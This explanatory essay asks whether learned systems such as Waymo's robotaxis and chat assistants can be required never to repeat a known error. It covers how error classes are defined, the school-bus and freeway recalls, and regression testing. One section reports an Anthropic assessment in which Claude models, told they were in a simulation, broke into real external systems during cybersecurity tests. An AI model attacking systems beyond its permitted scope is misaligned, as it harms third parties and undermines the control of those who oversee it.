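# Can a machine learning system be required never to repeat a known error?

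## Why a fleet of learning machines was expected never to repeat a mistake

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Companies that make such systems usually run many identical copies of the same one, such as a copy in every driverless taxi or a copy for each of thousands of simultaneous chatbot conversations. If one copy makes a mistake, any of them could have made it, so it seems that sending one correction to all of them should prevent it from happening again. The no-repeat standard turns this expectation into a requirement that no copy fail again in the same way after a stated date, by which the correction is in place.

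The expectation first arose about cars, and its clearest version is in *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018) by Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about driverless vehicles. Templeton argued that a human accident shows something about the way people have accidents, whereas a robocar accident "teaches us about a way robocars will never have an accident again". He started from insurance. Human drivers err in patterns, which actuaries can price because one driver's misjudged left turn does not stop the next driver from misjudging it too. The most that society can do is put up a "no left turn" sign or redesign the car. When a robocar team discovers a mistake, it looks for the cause at once and changes the software, and Templeton wrote that the particular mistake will generally not recur after that. He expected rival companies to learn part of the lesson too, since the circumstances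 of robocar accidents would be public.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said something similar in October 2015, when the company launched its Autopilot driver-assistance software. Asked by a reporter what set Autopilot apart from other carmakers' systems, he said that the whole fleet works as a network: "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*, 2015). Musk was claiming less than Templeton, who argued that the lessons would last. A lesson can reach every car and still be lost at the next update.

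Officials and companies also took up the idea. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), credited automated vehicles with a "learning advantage over humans" because a person may repeat the mistakes of millions of earlier drivers, while an automated vehicle can draw on the experience of thousands of other vehicles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, wrote in *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve* (2023) that each software update improves the entire fleet, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

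### Templeton's exceptions and a reader's objection

Templeton did not think his rule held everywhere. He was most confident about cases where a car perceives the scene correctly and then does the wrong thing, and much less confident about failures of perception. He pointed out that studying one false negative, where a car fails to notice something on the road, usually reveals little about the others, because they have similar consequences but different causes. Fog, snow and hidden pedestrians stay hard to deal with however many accidents they have already caused. He also allowed that some accidents happen for stupid reasons and teach only a rule that everybody knew and broke anyway. He seems to have added this line after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona later that month.

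Templeton was most doubtful about cars that a neural network drives alone. A neural network is a very large formula whose numbers come from training on examples, and in these cars it turns sensor readings into steering commands. After an accident, the makers would retrain the network until it no longer made that precise mistake or any other in their library of past mistakes. Templeton warned that the retraining might be very narrow, so that a slightly different situation could bring out the same flaw. He was reassured that only smaller teams were trying this. Waymo and the other large teams used neural networks mainly to improve perception, not to make driving decisions.

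That reassurance is weaker now. By 2023 Waymo was calling machine learning the "backbone" of its driving system, and was using it to make the driving smooth and human-like as well as to recognise objects and interpret scenes. The mistakes Templeton was most confident about, wrong decisions based on a correct view of the road, now come at least partly from learned components.

Mark Dionne, the first reader to comment on the post, pointed out on 9 March 2018 that fixing a robocar is very different from fixing a software bug, because nobody will find and tweak a piece of code. The team will probably retrain a massive "black box" network, he wrote. It can then re-run its millions of saved scenarios as a check, but it cannot prove that the modified network has no new bugs.

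Templeton replied the next day that only the more naive teams were trying to build an entire car out of neural networks. Networks that classify sensor data, Templeton said, don't have bugs; they have precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that it detects), and hard work can keep improving both. This is a sound answer about average safety, but it misses Dionne's point about repeated errors. Suppose that a new version raises recall on a test with 10,000 pedestrians from 99% to 99.5%. Misses fall from 100 to 50, but some of the 50 may be pedestrians whom the old version detected, possibly including the case that the company corrected last year.

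### Models, parameters and copies

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters. It is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as a camera image or a sentence, and θ is the list of parameters. The output may be a label, a steering angle or the next word of a reply. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

Training sets them. A program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, L, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones. It then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would make the loss smaller, and moves all the parameters a little way in that direction:

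θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the parameters of an already trained model and typically uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Retraining means producing new parameters from data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning.

At some point the developers freeze the parameters, package them with the ordinary code around them, and release the package as a version. A copy is one running instance of that version. All copies of a version have the same parameters, so they have the same flaws.

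Waymo's recall of June 2026 shows how cars running the same software can all have the same defect. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), puts the number of affected vehicles at 3,871 and the estimated share of them with the defect at 100%. That share is often far lower for a mechanical fault, such as a bad batch of brake hoses, because some of the parts are sound. Here the defect was in software that every recalled car was running, including the 3,864 that had not driven up to those cones that day.

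When every car in a fleet behaves the same way, the fleet can cause harm even if each car acts sensibly. Waymo's cars are trained to call for remote guidance at a traffic light that is not working, which is cautious behaviour for a single car. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out both signals and mobile networks, many of the cars stopped operating and blocked traffic, as Axios reported in *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Human drivers would have handled the dark junctions in different ways, some of them badly, so they would have been less likely to fail all at once.

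However, copies with identical parameters can still behave differently. Two cars may see the same cones from different angles and in different light. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same version can make an error the first time it is asked a question and not the second. A flaw that all copies share may therefore cause errors on only some exposures, where an exposure is one occasion on which one copy meets a situation of the relevant kind. A few drives past a row of cones without an error are weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

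### Learning happens at the company

Musk's phrase suggests a car that learns as it drives and passes on what it learns, and some drivers had that impression. Nextgov's *Tesla's Self-Driving Car Gets Smarter* (2015) includes the account of one early Autopilot user who at first had to hold the wheel to stop the car from following exit ramps off the interstate. The pull grew weaker each day, until one morning the car hesitated only slightly and needed no correction. This is one person's impression over a few days, and it doesn't show what had changed. Tesla was also building high-precision maps from its customers' drives at the time, and a better map of those exits could have produced the same effect as a better model.

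The process Fehrenbacher described is slower and more centralised. The cars upload the data they collect, and Tesla uses it to train its algorithms, tests the result and builds it into later software. A Tesla parked in a garage therefore benefits as much as one on the motorway, as evo, a British car magazine, observed. Even the car that made the mistake does not improve from it until the new software arrives.

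Most deployed systems keep their parameters fixed between releases, though some recommendation systems update themselves continually from their users' clicks. A chatbot may do better after a user corrects it, because the correction is now part of its input. Its parameters have not changed, so the correction does not carry over to another user who asks the same question.

There is always a gap between an error and its remedy, and every copy keeps the flaw until it is updated. Waymo's safety committee was reviewing entries into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix by 20 April 2026. The company began installing corrected software on 16 June and had it on all vehicles capable of driverless operation by 29 June, according to the filing with NHTSA. Before the remedy was complete, Waymo twice restricted freeway driving, which protected people but did not correct the model. During the June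 rollout, some vehicles had the corrected software and others did not. A no-repeat standard therefore needs a stated remedy date to establish whether a failure on 20 June, for example, was a repeat or a late instance of the original error.

### Why retraining is unlike fixing a line of code

Suppose a hand-written program makes a car wait two seconds at a certain kind of junction when it should wait three. A programmer can find the line, change the 2 to a 3, and search the rest of the program for anything else that depends on that number. Such fixes sometimes break something else, but the programmer can read the change and trace its effects through the code.

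Correcting a model by training leaves no such trail. A toy model with two parameters shows why. The model uses two measurements, cone density a and road-surface roughness b, each between 0 and 1, to judge whether a lane is closed. It computes the score w₁a + w₂b and outputs "closed" if the score is at least 1. Both parameters, w₁ and w₂, start at 1.

One day the car drives into a closed lane where a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the model outputs "open". The perceptron rule, a classic training rule for models of this kind, corrects such an error by adding each measurement to its own parameter, which gives w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 1.2. The score for the same lane is now 0.96 + 0.24 = 1.2, so the model correctly outputs "closed".

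An open lane with a smooth surface and a row of cones stored on the shoulder has a = 0.7 and b = 0. The old model gave it a score of 0.7 and correctly treated it as open. The new model gives it 1.12, so the car brakes on a clear freeway. Nobody changed anything specific to shoulders, but the correction changed how much cones count in every scene.

The damage was avoidable here, since parameters of 1 and 3 get both lanes right, with scores of 1.2 and 0.7. But the training step used only the failed case, which gave no indication of those values. A real network has billions of parameters instead of two, and each affects many behaviours, so no engineer can tell from the new numbers which behaviours have changed. The only general way to find out is to run the model and check, which is what Dionne had in mind with his saved scenarios.

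### When an error comes back

In the autumn of 2026 Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. The last three came after another software update, which Waymo had released on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins noted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). California barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA had just begun to ask whether an earlier update, meant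 to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses, had failed too.

Waymo finished sending the correction to every copy in June, but the October events show that doing so does not guarantee an end to the error. The correction may never have covered the October situations, or it may have covered them until a later release undid it. The cars may also have entered the lanes for a new reason that an observer at the roadside could not tell from the old one. None of this shows that the cars are dangerous on average. Waymo puts their rate of serious crashes at 95% below that of human drivers, a figure that Rivers also cites.

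When a new version fails at something the old version did correctly, engineers call the failure a regression, a term unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. Their standard defence is to run regression tests on every new version before release. Each test is a stored case with a rule for judging the outcome. In ordinary software, a programmer who fixes a bug writes a short test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and the test then runs automatically after every later change. Dionne's re-running of saved scenarios is the same practice. Waymo gave a small example of the first step, checking that a new version handles a known problem, in 2023. Very heavy fog had caused its cars trouble in the Balboa Terrace district of San Francisco, and when the company tried the scenario on a newer release, the software could get through. To guard against regression, Waymo would have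 to store that scenario and test every later release on it, and a pass would show only that the software could handle that fog and conditions closely resembling it.

To hold a fleet to the no-repeat standard, people must therefore first decide which failures count as the same error. Engineers then have to work out what tests they can build from a recorded failure and how much testing they need before they can call the error gone. They must correct the error, either in the model or in the ordinary code around it, and then preserve the correction through later retraining, which is harder. Finally, regulators and courts must decide how to judge from outside whether the fix has held.

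## Deciding whether two failures are the same error

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, eight weeks after the company finished installing a correction on every affected car. Most parents would call the second event a repeat of the first, but an engineer might answer that the two cars went wrong for different reasons. Both could be right, because "the same error" has at least four meanings, and it is unclear what a no-repeat standard requires until someone chooses one.

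A repeat occurs when, after the remedy date, a copy of the system encounters a situation in the error class and behaves in the same wrong way. Records can establish the remedy date once the last copy has been updated, but deciding which situations belong in the error class takes judgement. A company, a regulator and an injured person have different reasons for wanting the class to be narrow or wide.

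### Four ways to draw the class

The narrowest class holds a single input, such as the exact sensor readings that the car received or the exact words that the user typed. If x₀ is that input, then E = {x₀}. Developers use this definition when they replay a recorded failure through a new version to see whether the output is now right. A computer can recognise a repeat without human judgement by comparing two inputs number by number.

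On a road, though, exact repeats almost never happen. Even a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. A company could make its model memorise the right answer to x₀ and satisfy the standard for ever, while leaving the next child at a bus stop in as much danger as before. The definition is a little more useful for chatbots, since thousands of people may type the same short question, but it no longer covers that question if a user adds a comma.

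Engineers can widen the class to inputs close to the recorded one: E = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}, where ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between an input x and the recorded input x₀, both treated as lists of numbers, and ε is a small limit. This handles camera noise. But inputs that are close in pixels may be far apart in meaning, and vice versa. Viewing the same bus from across the road changes nearly every pixel. Folding away a distant stop arm changes only a few, but it reverses what the car should do.

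Regulators, school districts and passengers usually identify an error by the kind of situation and what the car wrongly does in it. For example, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA asked about every case in which a car passed a bus that was preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or just finishing, or that had its stop arm extended. Anyone with a video of the street can usually tell whether that has happened, without knowing anything about the software.

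The weakness of this definition is that one event fits many descriptions, and a small change of wording can greatly change which failures count as the same error. In June 2026 NHTSA described Waymo's freeway defect as entering "a closed freeway construction zone", whereas a recall in November concerned closed freeway lanes. A lane that police have closed after a crash, with no roadworks, fits only the November description. Rivers reports that Waymo issued a second recall on the same day in November, for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. That was a new error if the class is "passing a stopped school bus", but Waymo had known about it for a year if the class is "moving off while a signal to stay put is still in force".

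An error class can also be worded so that it includes unavoidable cases. NHTSA included buses whose stop arm is only beginning to extend, which makes sense for investigators who want to miss nothing. But a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and braking hard, at 7 m/s², takes v²/2a = 15.6²/14, or about 17 metres, to stop. If the arm starts to move when the car is 10 metres away, no driver could avoid passing the bus. A no-repeat standard has to exclude such cases.

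Engineers who must correct a failure care most about its internal cause, so they count two failures as the same error if the same fault in the system produced both. They can check this by replaying the recording of the later failure with the suspected part corrected. If the car still goes wrong, that part cannot be the whole explanation. This definition suits hand-written code, because a wrong line is either still there or gone.

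Classifying failures by cause suits learned systems less well. The toy model with one parameter for cones and one for road surface scored a closed lane at 0.8 when it needed 1. One engineer may blame the low weight on cones, another the low weight on rough surfaces, and a third the absence of any similar lane from the training data. All three explanations are true, but each puts the failure in a different class. Usually only the developer can replay the recordings, so outsiders must take its word for whether the cause was the same, and a developer that has promised no repeats has a motive to find a new cause every time.

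Injured people, their lawyers and their insurers may care only about the harm, and so treat two failures as the same error when they cause the same kind of injury or damage. This makes repeats easy to recognise, but the classes can be very broad. A car could strike a pedestrian on nearly any street in a city, and if every such accident after the first counts as a repeat, the standard would require no further accidents of that kind. The definition also leaves out near misses. If a car drives past a school bus and no child happens to step out, nobody is injured, so a later failure would not count as a repeat.

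### The school bus recall

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which the agency issued to open an investigation on 17 October 2025, describes the Atlanta incident. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended at the front to control where children cross. The car came from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and left along the bus's left side. NHTSA knew of only this one incident, from a media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

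Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district to Waymo, lists 19 times its cars illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, a car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The cars made more than one kind of mistake. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some cars that passed the first stop arm and halted abruptly beside the bus, and others that stopped briefly and then steered around it.

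Waymo traced the trouble to a software release in a filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Those features had not caused this behaviour earlier. A release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could compute that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way. On this account, the fault was a regression caused by the interaction between a new component and an old one.

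In Waymo's first known example, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The correction reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall, and Waymo later filed one.

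The recall report does not explain every violation that Austin's school district recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so Waymo left at least seven of them unexplained. The district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Most of the fleet did not have the August release until several weeks later. Waymo also wrote of "increased rates" of such events, so its cars had presumably passed some school buses before the release.

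Even the Atlanta incident may have had a different cause. Waymo told Reuters at the time, in a statement quoted by the car website The Autopian, that the car had approached from an angle at which "the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible". Failing to detect the signals is a different error from detecting them and then not waiting long enough. The first event in the recall report has the same date as the Atlanta incident, but Waymo did not name the city and said it found the event through its own monitoring. If this was the Atlanta car, Waymo has explained the event in two ways, and both may be true. If it was another car, the incident that set off the federal investigation may have had nothing to do with the fault that the recall corrected.

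### What happened after the remedy date

Austin's school district may have concluded too soon that the correction had failed. Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, and five of the 19 violations in the district came after that letter. But the rollout had only begun that day, and some of the five cars may still have had the old software. If the remedy date is 17 November, a failure on 14 November is a late instance of the original error.

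That defence does not cover the later incidents. Community Impact, a Texas news outlet, reported that Waymo received its 20th Austin citation on 1 December, two weeks after telling the district that the problem was fixed. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) describes another case, from 19 January, in which a car drove past in the opposite lane while children were waiting to cross and board.

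Whether these were repeats depends on how the error is defined. Waymo filed its recall report nine days after the December citation and did not include that citation among the 12 it linked to the fault. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, counted the later passes as repeats. He complained in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the public had "twice been promised Waymo fixed the problem". He was referring to the cars passing school buses, while Waymo had corrected one reason they do it.

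There may well have been other reasons. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", so it was evidently looking at how its cars recognise a bus's signals. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested to The Verge that a deeper cause was Waymo's shift towards end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor readings into driving decisions without separate modules and explicit safety rules. This is an outsider's suspicion, but it shows how broad a class of errors can become when it is defined by cause. Waymo may have removed the fault in November if it was one bad interaction between two components. But if the fault is the architecture, every later pass is a repeat, and so perhaps are mistakes that have nothing to do with buses.

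NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo's completion date, and that the agency will now look for their causes. NHTSA thus counted incidents by situation before determining what caused them.

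Knowing that most of the incidents came after the fix gives little idea of how well it worked. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and the period after the fix was much longer than the one before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the remedy date and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 1. A correction can therefore make an error less frequent even when most of the recorded cases come after it. The fix would still have failed a no-repeat standard, because a single incident after the remedy date would breach it.

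Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is some evidence of progress, but an incident can go uncited because somebody has to record the pass and report it. The Verge suggests that Austin's count is high partly because the city's buses carry cameras on their stop arms. Waymo's first example, the car that slowed to 5 mph, led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

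Waymo had argued earlier, when it announced the recall, that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports this claim and Waymo's refusal to suspend service near schools. Human drivers certainly do pass school buses illegally often. Austin's school district has mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation. A fair comparison would need the number of buses that each group of drivers met. Even if it showed that Waymo's cars fail less often, they could still have repeated a known error.

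### The car that asked for help

The pass of 12 January 2026 is the hardest to classify. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A bus on the other side of the undivided road had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

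The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, human drivers went past the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and no crash occurred.

This was clearly a repeat if errors are compared by situation, because a car passed a bus that had its stop arms extended. It even matches the defect Waymo described in its recall report, where cars that had stopped for a school bus "would proceed again" before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. It was not a repeat by the narrowest definition, since no earlier car had received those sensor readings.

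The answer changes if errors are classed by cause. The recalled fault made a car move because the software computed that the car was in somebody's way. Here the car stayed where it was until a person gave it wrong information. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but nothing in its account points to the old fault. The question suggests a different weakness, that the software could not tell from its own sensors whether the signals were active. If so, the January pass has more in common with Waymo's first explanation of Atlanta than with the fault the recall corrected.

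Comparing the harm they caused is the least useful way to decide whether two failures are the same error. Nobody was injured on 12 January or in any of the incidents behind the recall, so if harm means injury, there was nothing to repeat. If it means danger to children on their way to school, the 12 January pass is a repeat, but so is an accident in Santa Monica on 23 January, when a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and a Waymo car struck her. NHTSA reports that she had minor injuries and mentions no school bus. Correcting the way cars wait for buses could not have prevented that accident.

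The case also raises the question of what counts as part of the system. NHTSA's letter of December 2025 defined the system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", and asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays when a car meets a stopped school bus. If the agent in Michigan doesn't count, a company can avoid recorded repeats by sending its hardest decisions to people and blaming them for the wrong answers. If the agent does count, the no-repeat standard also covers people, who don't share parameters as copies of a model do. Waymo can tell one agent about the mistake, but the others can still make it, like Templeton's human drivers.

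The better choice is to count the agent as part of the system and the January pass as a repeat. Waymo designed the arrangement that let a one-word answer send a car past an extended stop arm, and it can change it. A child at the kerb faces the same danger whichever part of the system fails. This position is demanding because it holds a company responsible for causes it had not discovered when it promised a remedy. A company that finds the promise too broad can make a narrower one, but it would then have to tell the school district that it had corrected one reason for passing buses, a more modest assurance than Austin received in November 2025.

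### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Language models raise the same difficulties. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. If errors are classified by situation, all four incidents count as the same error, because in each one a model that believed or had been told it was in a simulation attacked a real system.

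The cause could be the network misconfiguration, which engineers can correct without changing the model, or the models' own behaviour. Anthropic judged that behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. If Anthropic corrected only the network settings, the same tendency could lead to another break-in wherever a model had a different route to the internet.

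A later incident is a repeat only if it happened after the company had recognised the first one and the stated remedy date had passed. Anthropic disclosed the four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026, but these dates don't show that three of them were repeats, because an incident may happen long before its disclosure. A company that discovers one break-in and then searches its old logs may find others that are just as old. If no later incident meets both conditions, the four are separate instances of one error, which became known when somebody found the first.

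### Recording a failure

Companies and regulators could settle many of these disputes in advance by defining the class of error in writing when they record the failure, before anyone knows which later incidents will fall inside it. Six entries are enough to define the class, and the right-hand column of the table shows how they might read for the school bus case.

| Entry | What to write | The school bus case |
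|---|---|---|
| Situation | What an observer at the scene could see | A school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the law requires the car to stop |
| Behaviour | What the system wrongly did | The car passes the bus, or stops and then moves off, before the lights are off and the arm is back |
| Harm | What happened, and what could have happened | No collision; a car could have struck a child crossing the road |
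| Suspected cause | The best current explanation, and who has checked it | The software computed that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, according to Waymo; some Austin cases remain unexplained |
| Boundary of the class | Doubtful cases that count, and cases that do not | Counts: any angle of approach, any lighting, and any move that follows remote advice. Does not count: a bus on the far side of a divided highway, or an arm that starts to extend when the car is too close to stop |
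| Remedy date | The day on which the last copy received the correction | 17 November 2025 |

The situation and behaviour entries don't mention the software, so a school district with a camera can apply them. The exception for divided highways comes from Texas law, as Community Impact explains it, and a fleet operating in several states would need to check each state's rule. The boundary entry takes the most work to write because its author has to anticipate disputes that later incidents might raise. Few people would have thought of remote advice before January 2026, for example.

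Engineers may revise the suspected cause as they learn more, but they should not revise the boundary of the class once the remedy date has passed. If the January pass turns out to have a new cause, it needs its own record and remedy date, and it also stays on the old record as a repeat. Otherwise a company could narrow the class after each new failure until it contained only the cases the company had already corrected.

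## Turning a known failure into regression tests

After a company defines an error class, it still has to test each new version for the error before release. Replaying the recorded failure checks only one case in the class, so engineers build a suite of regression tests from related cases. Each test needs a rule for judging the outcome, called the test oracle, which often takes more thought than the case itself.

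Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking assistant that uses a language model. On 14 April 2026, a guest with a British account types "Please move my arrival to 05/06/2026". The guest means 5 June, but the assistant reads the date in the American order and moves the booking to 6 May. The chain defines the error class as any situation in which the guest's account uses day-first dates, the guest writes a numeric date that makes sense in either order, and the assistant books the month-first date.

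### Saving and reproducing the failure

The engineers first save everything that could have influenced the assistant: the whole conversation, the chain's standing instructions, the account settings, the booking system's replies, the model version, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, and the date. The date matters because after 6 May the assistant might choose 5 June only because nobody can arrive in the past, so a test that uses the real clock could start to pass with the flaw still there.

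A test can miss an error if it doesn't recreate the state that triggers it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an example in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. A test that copied a user's exact words into a fresh session would not have triggered the bug. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

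The engineers then rerun the saved case on the version that failed. If the assistant books the wrong month in 12 of 20 runs, then at that rate the uncorrected version would pass a single run 40% of the time, but five runs in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the failure never appears, some part of the state is probably missing from the saved case, and the engineers should look for it before they close the case.

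### Recorded replay and simulation

Engineers can rerun a failure from a recording or rebuild it in a simulator. A recording contains what the sensors picked up, including dirt on the lens and odd reflections that a simulator would leave out. Recordings work well for testing perception, such as whether the new version detects a school bus in the frames where the old one missed it.

A recording becomes inaccurate as soon as the system acts differently from the version that was recorded. Suppose the old version drove past a bus at 10 metres a second, and the new version brakes at 5 m/s² when the bus comes into view. The new version would stop after two seconds and 10 metres. The old car travelled 20 metres in that time, so the recorded images come from a point 10 metres too far forward, and the gap grows by another 10 metres every second. Other road users in the replay also still react to the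 old car. A cyclist who swerved to avoid it still swerves, although the new car is not in the way.

Conversations have the same problem. If the corrected assistant asks the hotel guest "Do you mean 5 June or 6 May?", the recording can supply only the guest's next original message, which may be "Thanks". Developers often have a second language model play the user instead, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends for conversational assistants. They give the simulated guest the facts (British account, arriving on 5 June) so that it can answer whatever the assistant asks.

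Simulation can make the task too easy, since a simulated guest may write more clearly than a real one and a simulated bus may be easier to see. A sensible compromise is to replay the recording up to the moment of decision and simulate from there. With any method, the old version must fail about as often as it did on the saved case. If it doesn't, the reconstruction has left out something that matters.

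### Writing the test oracle

For the hotel, the simplest oracle looks up the booking in the database and compares the arrival date with 5 June. It should not rely on the assistant's reply, because an oracle that searched the reply for "05/06/2026" would pass a version that repeated the guest's words and then booked 6 May. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which an agent tells a customer "Your flight has been booked" and the test needs to check whether a reservation exists.

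The engineers must also decide how to score reasonable behaviour they did not anticipate. The hotel chain decides that the assistant passes if it asks which date the guest means before changing anything. Anthropic suggests a good check on such decisions, which is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. It also advises developers to keep a reference solution, a known good answer that passes the test, to prove that the task is possible and that the oracle accepts a correct result.

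Mistakes in oracles can distort test results substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. One grader had rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed these faults and ran the model in less restrictive surrounding software, so the graders account for only part of the gain. An oracle that accepts wrong behaviour is more dangerous to a no-repeat standard than one that rejects correct behaviour, because people are less likely to investigate a pass than a failure.

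A regression test can compare the output with an exact expected answer when that answer is a date. This works poorly for free text because a good reply can take many forms, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) explains. Tests can instead check whether a reply breaches stated limits, such as by introducing a new factual error or leaking a name, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) does.

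Another is metamorphic testing, which applies a change T to an input x and checks that some relation R holds between the outputs f(x) and f(T(x)). The tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either output. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the canonical response to the "oracle problem", the frequent lack of an easy, automatic way to tell whether a system has succeeded.

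Three relations apply to the hotel assistant. A British guest who writes "05/06/2026" should get the same booking as one who writes "5 June 2026". "05/06/2026" and "06/05/2026" from the same account should give bookings with the day and month exchanged. And "05/06/2026" should give different bookings for British and American accounts. An assistant that always reads the month first misreads British dates but still satisfies the second relation, and only the other two expose the error. Engineers therefore need relations that the known error violates, and they should confirm the violation on the old version.

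If a car is waiting behind a school bus, adding light rain to its camera images should not change its decision to wait. Enough fog hides the bus, and then no driver could be expected to make the same decision, so someone has to choose at what point this requirement stops applying.

Sometimes the relation is already available. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests world models, which are learned systems that predict how a scene will develop. Each test pairs a video of a physically possible event with a video of an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The oracle checks only that the possible video gets the higher plausibility score, so it doesn't need a correct score for either video.

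### Reducing the case and generating neighbours

The guest's message came at the end of a long conversation about breakfast and parking. The engineers remove the earlier parts of the conversation one at a time and measure the failure rate after each removal. They have to compare rates because a single pass could be luck. With 20 runs each, a drop from 12 failures to 9 could easily be chance, but a drop from 12 to none is almost certainly real.

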